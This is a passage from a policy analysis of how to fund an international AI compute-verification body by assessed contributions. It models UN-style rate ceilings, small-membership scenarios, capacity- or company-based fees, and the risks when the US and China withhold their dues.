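If all 193 UN members joined, the body could copy the UN scale unchanged. The United States would pay 22 percent, or $44 million, and China 20.004 percent, or $40 million. Japan would pay the third most, $13.9 million.

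This result depends on nearly everyone joining. When states are missing, the remaining rates have to rise. Suppose the body holds the American rate at 22 percent, as the OPCW does, and the members' UN rates add up to S. China's rate is then

20.004 × 78 ÷ (S − 22).

This reaches 22 percent when S falls to about 92.9, so China would reach the ceiling if the absent states accounted for just over 7 percent of the UN scale, slightly more than Japan's rate alone.

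### If thirteen states joined

An agreement might well start with a small group. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that the United States, China and other countries that can make advanced chips negotiate first and that others join later. Taiwan, which makes most cutting-edge chips, would be a special case because it is not a UN member and so has no UN rate.

This example uses 13 UN members with large AI or chip industries, or ambitions to build them. Their rates come from the General Assembly resolution that sets the current scale.

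1. Add the 13 UN rates. The United States and China have 42.004 percent between them and the other 11 have 29.429, which makes 71.433.
2. Divide 100 by 71.433. The result is 1.3999, so every rate has to rise by about 40 percent.
3. Multiply each rate by 1.3999. The United States owes 30.8 percent and China 28.0, a top-two share of 58.8 percent.
4. Apply a 22 percent ceiling. This takes 8.8 points off the American rate and 6.0 off the Chinese rate.
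5. Divide the remaining 56 percent among the other 11 states. Their UN rates add up to 29.429, so each pays 56 ÷ 29.429, or 1.903 times its UN rate.

The last column of the table shows what happens if only one of the two powers joins.

| State | UN rate (%) | Both powers, no ceiling (%) | Both powers, 22% ceiling (%) | One power, 22% ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000 | 30.8 | 22.0 | 22.0 or absent |
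| China | 20.004 | 28.0 | 22.0 | 22.0 or absent |
| Japan | 6.930 | 9.7 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| Germany | 5.692 | 8.0 | 10.8 | 15.1 |
| United Kingdom | 3.991 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| France | 3.858 | 5.4 | 7.3 | 10.2 |
| Canada | 2.543 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| South Korea | 2.349 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| Netherlands | 1.298 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| India | 1.106 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Israel | 0.609 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
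| United Arab Emirates | 0.574 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Singapore | 0.479 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

If the United States and China both joined, the 22 percent ceiling would lower their combined share to 44 percent and raise every other member's bill by 36 percent. Japan's bill would be 60 percent as large as the American bill, although its economy was only 22 percent as large in the 2017–2022 income data behind the UN scale and is relatively smaller today. The ceiling would also make the American and Chinese bills equal, which might suit two governments that each dislike paying more than the other.

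The burden looks lighter in dollars. Japan's bill would rise by $7 million, from $19.4 million to $26.4 million. The last step of the UN calculation already adds more than that, $11 million, to Japan's UN bill. Japan could afford the increase at this budget, but its government would still have to explain why it was subsidising two larger economies.

These figures slightly understate the ceiling's effect, because the UN rates already reflect the UN's own ceiling. Before that ceiling is applied, the American rate is 25.283 percent and the Chinese rate is 19.374 percent. If the new body started from those rates, the United States would owe about 34.8 percent and China 26.6 percent. The new body's ceiling would then shift 17.4 percentage points to other members instead of 14.8, but each member's final rate would be the same as in the table.

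### If one of the two stayed outside

Without China, the UN rates of the other 12 states add up to 51.429. The American share before any ceiling is 22 ÷ 51.429, or 42.8 percent. Without the United States, the total is 49.433 and China's share is 40.5 percent.

If either the United States or China stayed out, a 22 percent ceiling on the other would leave 78 percent of the budget to the remaining 11 states. Each would pay 2.650 times its UN rate (78 ÷ 29.429), or 39 percent more than if both powers were members. Japan would pay $36.7 million, only $7.3 million less than the one large power.

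The 11 states might also get much less for their money. According to Epoch AI figures from 2025 that Gomes cites, the United States had about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 percent. (GPUs are the chips most widely used to train and run AI, and a cluster is a large group of them working together.) On those figures, an inspectorate without the United States could check at most about a quarter of the world's capacity. One without China could check up to about 85 percent, but members worried mainly about Chinese AI might see little point in it.

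The body could avoid raising other members' bills by not asking them to cover the absent power's share, as WHO did. With 13 states and the 22 percent ceiling, Japan would still pay $26.4 million and the body would have $156 million to spend. That might be enough if it had fewer sites to inspect.

Without a ceiling, one country can pay nearly all of an organisation's costs. The founders of the Shanghai organisation include China, Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Laos. If those six states shared costs in proportion to their UN rates, China would pay 87 percent. Including the other founders would lower this figure, but few countries outside the rich world have UN rates above 1 percent.

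### Why a ceiling is harder to accept in a small body

In the UN, the ceiling shifts 3.3 percentage points of the budget to the other members, raising their bills by about 4 percent on average. Among 13 states, it shifts more than four times as many points. This is because removing small payers raises the percentages of the largest ones, which puts more of their share above the ceiling, and leaves fewer states to take on the excess.

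When both powers are at a ceiling of C percent, every other member below the ceiling pays its UN rate multiplied by

(100 − 2C) ÷ (S − 42.004).

As S falls towards 42, the denominator approaches zero and the other members' bills rise steeply. In a body of five members with major chip or chip-equipment industries (the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands), the UN rates add up to 52.581, and the two powers would owe 80 percent without a ceiling. A 22 percent ceiling would cap Japan as well as the two powers, raising South Korea's rate from 4.5 to 21.9 percent and the Dutch rate from 2.5 to 12.1 percent. A body of four members could not use a 22 percent ceiling, because together they could pay at most 88 percent of the budget.

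A small body can choose a different ceiling. These are the results for the 13 states:

| Ceiling | United States and China together (%) | Japan (%) | Germany (%) | India (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 9.7 | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 50.0 | 11.8 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 22% | 44.0 | 13.2 | 10.8 | 2.1 |
| 15% | 30.0 | 15.0 | 13.9 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 20.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.4 |

At 10 percent, the figure often linked to Palme, eight of the 13 states would be at the ceiling, and Canada and South Korea would pay as much as the United States. Japan and Germany would pay less than under a 15 percent ceiling, because the ceiling would now apply to them too. The cost would shift to the Netherlands, India, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, with India paying almost five times its UN rate. A low ceiling might work among 193 states, but it would be very hard to persuade a group of 13 to accept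 one.

The founders could reduce the problem by admitting more members. Even countries with no AI industry would help, because each would take on part of the excess, though usually a very small part. If all 193 UN members except the United States joined and China's share were capped at 22 percent, Japan would pay 9.3 percent, half its share in the 12-state version.

### Charging by computing capacity or by site

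The UN scale is based on income, which has no direct connection with the work inspectors do. A verification body could instead charge each state according to its AI computing capacity or the number of its sites that need inspection. The OPCW already does something like this when it bills states for the inspectors who verify the destruction of their chemical weapons.

The choice of measure makes an enormous difference to the top-two share:

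| Basis | United States (%) | China (%) | Top-two share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares among 13 states | 7.7 | 7.7 | 15.4 |
| Cloud regions with GPUs | | | 49 |
| UN scale, 13 states, no ceiling | 30.8 | 28.0 | 58.8 |
| Half UN scale, half computing capacity | 53 | 22 | 74 |
| Computing capacity | 75 | 15 | 90 |

The capacity figures come from Epoch AI. The cloud region figure comes from a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (also cited by Gomes), which found 49 GPU-equipped regions in the United States and China and 52 in all other countries. A cloud region is an area where a company rents out computing power from one or more data centres. A region is only a rough substitute for a site, and the count omits private data centres that AI companies use for their own training.

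Still, the two governments might argue over the measure, given the gap between 49 and 90 percent. China's share would fall from 28 percent on the UN scale to 15 percent on computing capacity, while the American share would more than double. The United States has spent decades trying to lower its rates, so it would probably reject a formula that charged it three quarters of the budget. The country would have more reason to accept a charge per site, because a site with a million chips would cost it no more than one with ten thousand. But the larger site would take more work to inspect, and a per-site charge would reward countries for concentrating their chips in a few places.

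An inspectorate could easily charge states by capacity, because its inspectors would already be collecting the data. But the charge would also give states a financial reason to declare fewer chips. The saving would be trivial for a government that wanted to hide a secret project, but states would have money at stake in disputes over how to count old, idle or foreign-owned chips. Members of the Committee on Contributions already argue about exchange rates and censuses for the same reason.

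Capacity can also change much faster than national income. A country's rate could jump within a year if it opened one very large data centre. Averaging capacity over several years, as the UN does with national income, would smooth the jump, but the average would lag behind current capacity.

A 22 percent ceiling would cancel most of the effect of charging by capacity. With the United States cut from 75 percent to 22, the other members would have to cover 78 percent in proportion to their own capacity. China, with 15 of the remaining 25 points of capacity, would owe 46.8 percent, so the ceiling would cut its share to 22 percent too. The other countries, which together have a tenth of the world's capacity, would then pay 56 percent of the budget. Once both powers are at the ceiling, they owe a combined 44 percent on any measure, and the choice of measure affects only how the other countries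 divide the rest.

### Charging the companies

The main alternative to state shares is to make AI companies pay. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* for organisations that would check AI systems, mainly under American law. AI companies currently usually choose and pay their own evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could take risky securities from one credit rating agency to another until they got the rating they wanted.

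Under the plan, the law would require companies to pay into a common fund in advance. Fees would depend on a company's size and how much work its systems required. A separate administrator would choose and pay the verifiers. Companies could object to a verifier with a conflict of interest, but could not select one or make payment depend on the result. Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for incidents and repeat tests.

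The United States has precedents for charging companies for oversight. Public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors, and those that refuse face legal action. Since 1992, drug makers have paid fees towards the cost of government reviews of their products.

AI companies could easily afford these amounts. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that international governance could concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies, and expects the cost of a leading training run to reach billions of dollars. If ten companies split a $200 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million, or 1 percent of the cost of a $2 billion training run.

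The plan would be harder to apply to a treaty body because an international agency cannot normally sue a company that refuses to pay. Each member state would have to pass and enforce a law requiring payment. Even US rules are still far from the system that Kalkar and colleagues want. A California law passed in September 2026 lets the state approve independent verifiers but does not require AI developers to use them.

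Company fees would not spread the cost across more countries either. Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so nearly all the money might still come from the same two countries. If their governments collected the fees and passed them on, either one could withhold the money, much as it can with an assessed contribution now. Companies could instead pay the body directly, but a government could still repeal the law requiring the fees or forbid its companies to pay.

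The body could not bill a company for some of the most important inspections, because a state that broke an AI agreement might do so in a military laboratory or a secret government data centre. Members would have to pay for these inspections themselves, and they would again need a scale to divide the cost.

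## Does capping each state's share weaken the power to withhold?

A ceiling protects an organisation from a withholding state only if the organisation can still do its work with what the other members pay. Let t be the largest shortfall, as a percentage of its yearly budget, that the organisation can absorb through savings, reserves and extra payments by other members. Let c be the ceiling, and suppose the two largest payers are both at the ceiling.

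Suppose each state's share is capped at c, and the organisation can survive losing a share t of its dues. If two states pay the maximum, it can withstand one of them withholding if c is no larger than t, but both withholding only if 2c is no larger than t. With the United States and China both at 22 percent, it would have to survive losing 44 percent of its dues. An organisation that could survive losing only 22 percent would need a ceiling of 11 percent.

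Real organisations lose some work with every unpaid bill rather than breaking at a single point, so a state has some leverage even when its share is well below t. The model is still a useful check on the common assumption that a ceiling which works against one large payer also works against two.

### How much can an organisation absorb?

The value of t is a judgement, and it depends heavily on how long the money stays away. An organisation can repeat its savings every year but can spend its reserves only once. If it can save s each year, other members will add u each year, and it holds reserves of R, all as percentages of a year's budget, then over n years

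t = s + u + R ÷ n.

The UN's cash crisis gives rough values. Officials tried to save about $600 million in 2025, or 16 percent of the budget. In 2024 the UN borrowed $607 million from its reserves, or about 18 percent of the 2026 budget. Other members have not offered to pay the missing American dues, so u is zero.

| Length of the shortfall | t (%) | Highest safe ceiling if one power withholds (%) | Highest safe ceiling if both withhold (%) |
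|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34 | 34 | 17 |
| 2 years | 25 | 25 | 12 |
| 3 years | 22 | 22 | 11 |
| 5 years | 20 | 20 | 10 |

On these figures, the UN could operate without the American contribution for about three years if it started with full reserves. It could not last even one year if the two largest payers both withheld, because together they owe 42 percent of contributions.

The savings figure is the most debatable, because the UN did less work as well as spending less. Human Rights Watch reports that the UN human rights office carried out 5,000 missions in 2025, down from 11,000 the year before, and that many UN teams investigating atrocities had only 40 to 60 percent of their planned staff. In February 2025, the Human Rights Council set up an inquiry into abuses in eastern Congo, which did not hire its first team members until June 2026. Anyone who thinks the UN was failing at its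 job by then would put t well below 34 percent.

In UN Today's *The UN at a Financial Crossroads*, Ronny Patz, a researcher on UN finances, is doubtful about both savings and outside help. Most of the UN's costs are for staff, which an organisation cannot defer to the next year. He said the UN needed to cut 15 to 30 percent, while moving staff to cheaper cities would save around 1 percent or less. He also said Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden had become more restrictive with their own aid and "cannot jump in". He expected the UN to get by with some voluntary money and a "shadow budget", a smaller spending plan behind the official one, as UNESCO did after 2011.

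Patz and Klaus Goetz also wrote *Managing Money and Discord at the UN*, a book on UN budgeting. In a review, Haug (2023) credits them with connecting the technical side of budgets to the politics between member states and UN officials.

An organisation's own financial rules also affect how much damage withholding does. *How to End the United Nations’ Current Financial Crisis*, a policy brief from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argues that the UN's rules made the damage worse instead of absorbing it.

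The clearest example is the rule on returning unspent money, which would have cost the UN about 13 percent of its 2026 regular budget, according to Xinhua, in addition to any unpaid bills. Members suspended the rule in June 2026, which raised t without changing anyone's rate.

The effect of withholding also depends on whether the money is late or never comes. A UN official told The National (2026) that non-payment is far more dangerous than late payment, since work usually resumes once the money arrives. Reserves can cover a delay, but only spending cuts or other members' payments can make up for a permanent loss. A delay alone can harm a weapons inspectorate, so its t is probably lower than the UN's.

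### Lower ceilings on the present UN scale

The rates that the UN General Assembly set for 2025 to 2027 can be used to work out what a lower ceiling would cost. The members other than the United States and China owe 57.996 percent between them. If both powers were at a ceiling of c percent, every other rate would be multiplied by

(100 − 2c) ÷ 57.996.

For simplicity, this ignores the minimum rate and the cap for the least developed countries.

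| Ceiling (%) | United States and China together (%) | Increase in other members' rates | Japan (%) | Germany (%) | India (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 (present scale) | 42.0 | | 6.9 | 5.7 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 40.0 | 3% | 7.2 | 5.9 | 1.14 |
| 15 | 30.0 | 21% | 8.4 | 6.9 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 38% | 9.6 | 7.9 | 1.53 |

A ceiling of 20 percent, which Congress once demanded, would hardly reduce the UN's dependence on the United States and China. At 15 percent, Japan would pay about $50 million a year more on the 2026 budget and India about $8 million more. At 10 percent, the figure often linked to Palme, Japan would pay $91 million more and India $14 million more, while the United States would save about $414 million a year and China $345 million. Below about 9.6 percent, Japan would reach the ceiling too, and countries with smaller economies would have to cover part of its bill.

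Britain and France would face a second increase in peacekeeping, where the permanent members of the Security Council pay for poorer countries' discounts. If the Assembly kept those discounts, a 10 percent ceiling on the regular budget would cut the peacekeeping rates of the United States and China to about 14 percent each. To make up the difference, the permanent members' surcharge would have to rise from 19 percent to about 40. Britain's peacekeeping rate would rise from 4.7 percent to about 7.7, adding roughly $150 million a year at the current peacekeeping budget. Russia's rate would rise by the same proportion.

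### Four ways the money can stop

The power of a ceiling depends on what the two governments do, and in particular on whether one's decision affects the other's.

| What happens | With a 22% ceiling | With a 15% ceiling | With a 10% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One power withholds | 22% of dues missing | 15% missing | 10% missing |
| Both withhold for separate reasons | 44% missing | 30% missing | 20% missing |
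| Each pays only if the other does, and one stops | 44% missing | 30% missing | 20% missing |
| One withholds and its rival pays instead | Rival provides 44% | Rival provides 30% | Rival provides 20% |

#### One power withholds

A lower ceiling helps most against withholding, because it reduces both the immediate loss and the debt that a state can build up before it loses its vote under Article 19. That limit is two years of contributions, which comes to 44 percent of a year's budget for a state at the 22 percent ceiling and would come to 20 percent if the ceiling were 10 percent.

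A ceiling can also prevent some withholding. Chen (2024), in *The Liquidity Crisis at the United Nations*, distinguishes American withholding that depends on a condition, such as a reform, from withholding that no UN action can end. Congress's 25 percent limit on peacekeeping payments causes the second kind, and by 2024 it had produced $1.1 billion in arrears. Congress's limit on regular budget payments has produced none because it is 22 percent, the same as the UN's ceiling.

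The deal of 2000 therefore removed one cause of American debt in the regular budget. Raising the ceiling again, as some of its critics would like, might not bring in more money. At 25 percent, the UN would bill the United States about $104 million more a year, but that amount would go unpaid unless Congress changed the limit in American law.

#### Both withhold for separate reasons

According to Human Rights Watch, the regular budget was missing nearly half of its money throughout 2024 and for ten months of 2025. The United States was withholding or paying late, and China did not finish paying its 2024 dues until 27 December or its 2025 dues until 29 October. The two governments did not need to coordinate to cause this gap. If each independently refused to pay in one year out of five, both would refuse in only about one year out of 25, but if both pay late every year, the gap recurs every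 year.

The present ceiling of 22 percent is too high to protect the UN if a state paying that share withholds it. By the estimates above, a ceiling of 15 percent would protect the UN for one year of withholding, and a ceiling of 10 percent would protect it for almost five.

The other members would then have to provide 70 or 80 percent of the budget, and many of them pay late as well. By Chen's count, only 51 of the 193 members paid their 2024 bills within the 30 days allowed. Japan, which would take on more of the cost than any other country, still owed $152 million at the end of April 2026, according to the United Nations. Even so, a budget that depends on dozens of medium-sized payers is safer than one that depends on two, because dozens of countries are unlikely to withhold their money at the same time.

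#### Each makes payment depend on the other's

Suppose each power announces that it will pay only if the other does. This can make payment more secure, because a government considering stopping knows that the organisation would lose its rival's money too. But if either one stops for any reason, both do, so the organisation must be able to survive losing both at once. A ceiling therefore helps only if twice the ceiling (2c) is no larger than the share of income the organisation can survive losing (t).

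Neither government is known to have set this condition at the UN, but the United States has reportedly set a different condition involving China for paying its dues. *US wants curbs on China as a condition for paying UN dues* (Brunnstrom, 2026) cites a report by the news agency Devex that the American terms of April 2026 included stopping China from channelling tens of millions of dollars a year into a discretionary fund in the Secretary-General's office. China's mission answered that attempts to block its cooperation with the UN were "doomed to fail".

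If the report is right, the Secretary-General could not satisfy one of the UN's two largest payers without offending the other. A lower ceiling would reduce the money at risk but would not make their demands easier to reconcile.

The danger is greater for an AI verification body. Each power would join mainly to see the other inspected, so each would be tempted to stop paying as soon as it suspected the other of cheating, which is also when the inspectors would have the most to do. The founding agreement could at least require each state to pay its dues whatever other members do.

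#### One withholds and its rival fills the gap

If a state withholds its contribution and a rival pays it instead, the organisation loses no money but becomes more dependent on the rival. The rival could end up providing 44 percent of the budget under a 22 percent ceiling, or 20 percent under a 10 percent ceiling. A lower ceiling can therefore limit how much one state dominates the funding, but it can also make that dominance cheaper to achieve. Covering the American share of the 2026 regular budget would cost China about $760 million a year at the present 22 percent, and $345 million at 10 percent.

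In a small organisation, replacing a withheld contribution would cost little whatever the ceiling. If an AI verification body had an annual budget of $200 million, for example, either of the two largest payers could replace the other's 22 percent share for $44 million a year.

A ceiling on dues does not stop a state from giving more voluntarily, so the other members would need a separate rule to prevent that. So far, China has mostly not filled the gap left by the United States. The Foreign Policy Research Institute found little change in China's contributions to the UN system in the year after Premier Li Qiang called for a revival of multilateralism. China also gives far less to the discretionary fund that Washington objects to than the United States owes.

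### Equal shares for the two powers

The United States and China could also agree to pay equal shares, which would be about 21 percent each on the present UN scale. Any ceiling of 20 percent or less would make their shares equal automatically, as the 22 percent ceiling did in the example with 13 states.

Equal shares could prevent some quarrels between the two largest payers, since neither could complain that it was subsidising the other or claim a larger say because it paid more. Each would also have the same leverage from withholding. A government may find an equal share easier to defend at home than one set by a formula, and Germany accepted parity with the United States in NATO's common budgets for political reasons.

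Giving the two largest payers equal shares would not reduce the combined loss if both stopped paying. Two shares of 21 percent add up to 42 percent, the same as shares of 22 and 20. The arrangement would also need a rule for when one economy outgrows the other, or the two governments would have to renegotiate with every new scale of assessments.

A cap would be harmful if the organisation billed each of the two largest payers only for as much as the other had actually paid. A default by one would then cancel both contributions, turning a loss of 21 percent into a loss of 42, even if the defaulting state had done nothing to persuade its rival to withhold.

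### The cost to smaller states

The obvious objection to a lower ceiling is that other states would have to pay more. Chen calls the scales of assessments "zero-sum games" and considers a cut in the American share impossible as long as the Fifth Committee decides by consensus. The peacekeeping figures support him, because Britain, France and Russia would have to pay much more, and any one of them could block a consensus.

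Most earlier cuts were easier because new members were joining and could take on part of the cost, as Mir noted in *Financing UN Peacekeeping* (2019). Almost every country is now a member, so existing members would have to pay for any further cut.

The Assembly could protect poor countries by charging the shortfall from a lower ceiling only to states with above-average income. Excluding the two largest payers, those states owe somewhat less than 58 percent of the budget, so their rates would have to rise by more than 38 percent to pay for a 10 percent ceiling. The sums would still be small for rich governments. Japan could afford the extra charge of more than $91 million a year, but it already complains about its present rate.

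The objection is weaker for an organisation that does not yet exist, because its founders could set a low ceiling without raising any member's bill. They would still have to persuade the middle-sized economies to pay almost as much as the two powers, which would be hardest if the organisation had few members.

### Would the powers care less?

A state that pays less may take less interest in the organisation. In the model, when c is below t, a state can stop paying without doing much harm. This gives it little leverage, but also less reason to pay, since the organisation will carry on without its money. A lower ceiling therefore weakens withholding as a threat but may make it more attractive as a way to save money.

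Experience so far gives this objection limited support. The United States withheld dues both when its share was 25 percent and when it was 22 percent, and it did not fully pay a bill of only about $19 million from the chemical weapons inspectorate. Since a high share has not kept it committed, a lower one might not make much difference.

A 10 percent ceiling would also lower the two powers' UN staffing targets, which depend partly on budget shares. The American target would fall by 6.6 percent of the posts covered and the Chinese target by 5.5 percent. China might not think the saving was worth the lower target.

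There is also a reasonable case for letting large payers withhold. Chen describes a line of research that treats member states as principals, or employers, and international officials as their agents. On this view, withholding funds is one way for governments to control officials who pursue their own goals, so a ceiling that made withholding harmless would remove a check on a badly run organisation.

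The argument would be stronger if members could cut the money only as a group. They already control officials through the budget, which the Assembly has tried to adopt by consensus since 1986. Chen points out that Congress kept withholding after winning that concession. When one state withholds money for work the others have approved, it overrules the other members as well as the officials.

### Influence through other money

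Even a very low ceiling would apply to only a small part of the money governments give the UN. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States contributed $14.27 billion to the whole UN system in 2024. By Chen's figures, its bill for the regular budget that year was $762 million, about 5 percent of the total.

Erin Graham, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, argues in *Money and multilateralism* (2015) that different funding rules amount to different ways of governing. Members who must pay dues into a common budget decide together how to spend it, whereas donors who give voluntarily and attach restrictions each decide for themselves, which makes the organisation more like a set of separate bilateral arrangements.

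In 2021, donors earmarked 61 percent of the UN system's $60 billion, meaning that they set conditions on its use, according to Graham's *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations* (2024). The UN's governing bodies have no direct control over that money, so an equal vote in them gives a poor country less influence than it seems to. Because wealthy states earmark most of what they give, Graham also rejects the complaint that they lack influence by having only one vote each. Her figures cover aid and development work as well as the Secretariat, so they do not show that donors control the regular budget.

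In the 1960s the UN changed its rules to accept offers from states such as the Netherlands and Sweden to pay for particular projects in addition to their general contributions. Decades later, donors used the same rules to replace general contributions with earmarked ones.

Large payers can also shrink the common budget. The Global Observatory's *Why UN Financing Matters For Effective Multilateralism* (2024) describes how, in the 1980s, Western governments began to oppose any growth in assessed budgets, partly to counter the majority that developing countries had gained in the Assembly. A percentage ceiling does not prevent this because it limits the largest state's share of the budget, not the budget's size.

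Graham's study of climate funds, *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design*, suggests that powerful states will look for other ways to gain influence if a ceiling weakens their power to withhold. Funds linked to development banks give larger donors more votes. At climate funds within the UN system, where equal voting is the norm, Graham finds that wealthy states pushed instead for rules that let them earmark their money. They could then control how the funds used it, even though developing countries appeared to have an equal say.

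The same could happen after a cut in the ceiling. If the United States saved $414 million a year and gave the same amount back in earmarked gifts, the UN would have more money than before, but Washington would have more control over how the UN spent it. A limit on the total that any state may give, including gifts, would prevent this, but the organisation would have to turn money away.

Tom Fletcher, the UN's humanitarian chief, faced that choice in April 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Official Would Reject US Funds with Discriminatory Conditions* (2026) reports that he said he could not take American money tied to restrictions on abortion care, although he knew the money would save millions of lives. His office could refuse, but an agency with fewer other donors might not be able to.

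The laws that cut off American money to UNESCO can also influence decisions even when the US withholds nothing. When the General Assembly gave Palestine more rights to participate in May 2024, members avoided a cut-off partly by adding a paragraph saying Palestine remained an observer without a vote, according to Chen. One of these laws covers gifts as well as dues, so a lower ceiling on dues would have removed only a small part of the threat.

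Governments can apply pressure without using their UN contributions. Under a US spending law for 2026, the Secretary of State must consider how countries vote at the UN when deciding on aid to them, according to the Congressional Research Service. China works through the budget committees. UN diplomats told Human Rights Watch that Chinese and Russian experts on the Assembly's budget advisory committee, who are supposed to be independent, essentially follow their governments' lead on human rights posts. China also tried, with Russian support, to remove many such posts from the 2026–27 peacekeeping budget. To do this it needed only a seat at the negotiations, which it would still have if its assessment rate were 10 percent.

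Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Financing the United Nations* lists the unequal influence of member states among the main problems. It recommends reforming assessed contributions and setting rules to keep voluntary money in line with what members have asked the UN to do.

### Rewarding a state that did not pay

If the Assembly lowered the ceiling now, its largest debtor would get the largest discount. Other governments could conclude that refusing to pay is a good way to get a lower rate. Chen reports that some members resented the 2000 deal for this reason but decided it was worth accepting to keep the United States engaged.

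They got something of value in return, but it did not last. From 2001 to 2016 Congress regularly allowed peacekeeping payments above its 25 percent limit, though not always enough to cover the full bill, and it has not allowed them since. Meanwhile, other states have begun to "disassociate" themselves from parts of the regular budget they dislike, such as the funding of Human Rights Council resolutions. Chen sees this as following the American example.

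The Assembly could make a lower ceiling conditional, so that a state's rate went back up if it fell behind on its payments. It promised a review of this kind in 2000 but never used it to reverse the cut. An automatic rule would be more credible, but it would increase the bill of a state that was already refusing to pay. A new organisation could include a ceiling in its founding agreement without rewarding any state for past behaviour.

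### Raising t, or the cost of withholding

Larger reserves would let the UN survive a bigger shortfall without shifting costs between members. If the UN cut spending by 16 percent, it would need reserves of about 26 percent of its budget, or $900 million, to last a year without contributions from the two largest payers. That is about $290 million more than it borrowed in 2024. A 10 percent ceiling would give longer protection but would shift about $760 million to other members every year. The drawback of a reserve is that, under the present scale, the two states whose default it is meant to cover would provide 42 percent of the money. An endowment would have the same problem, though its income would continue.

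Other measures would increase the penalty for withholding. In 2019 the Secretary-General calculated that taking away votes after one year of arrears instead of two would have brought in another $262 million from 48 states. Losing a vote may not worry a permanent member of the Security Council much. According to Human Rights Watch, the International Labour Organization imposed a different penalty, cancelling the appointment of a senior American official as its deputy head because the United States was late with its payments.

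Multi-year commitments could also help, but only if the legislatures that approve the money consider themselves bound by them. The Center on International Cooperation's *Financing the United Nations* (2026) advises the next Secretary-General to base budgets on the payments likely to arrive, which the Secretary-General can do alone. Only the member states can change the rule on when states in arrears lose their vote, or the balance between assessed and voluntary contributions.
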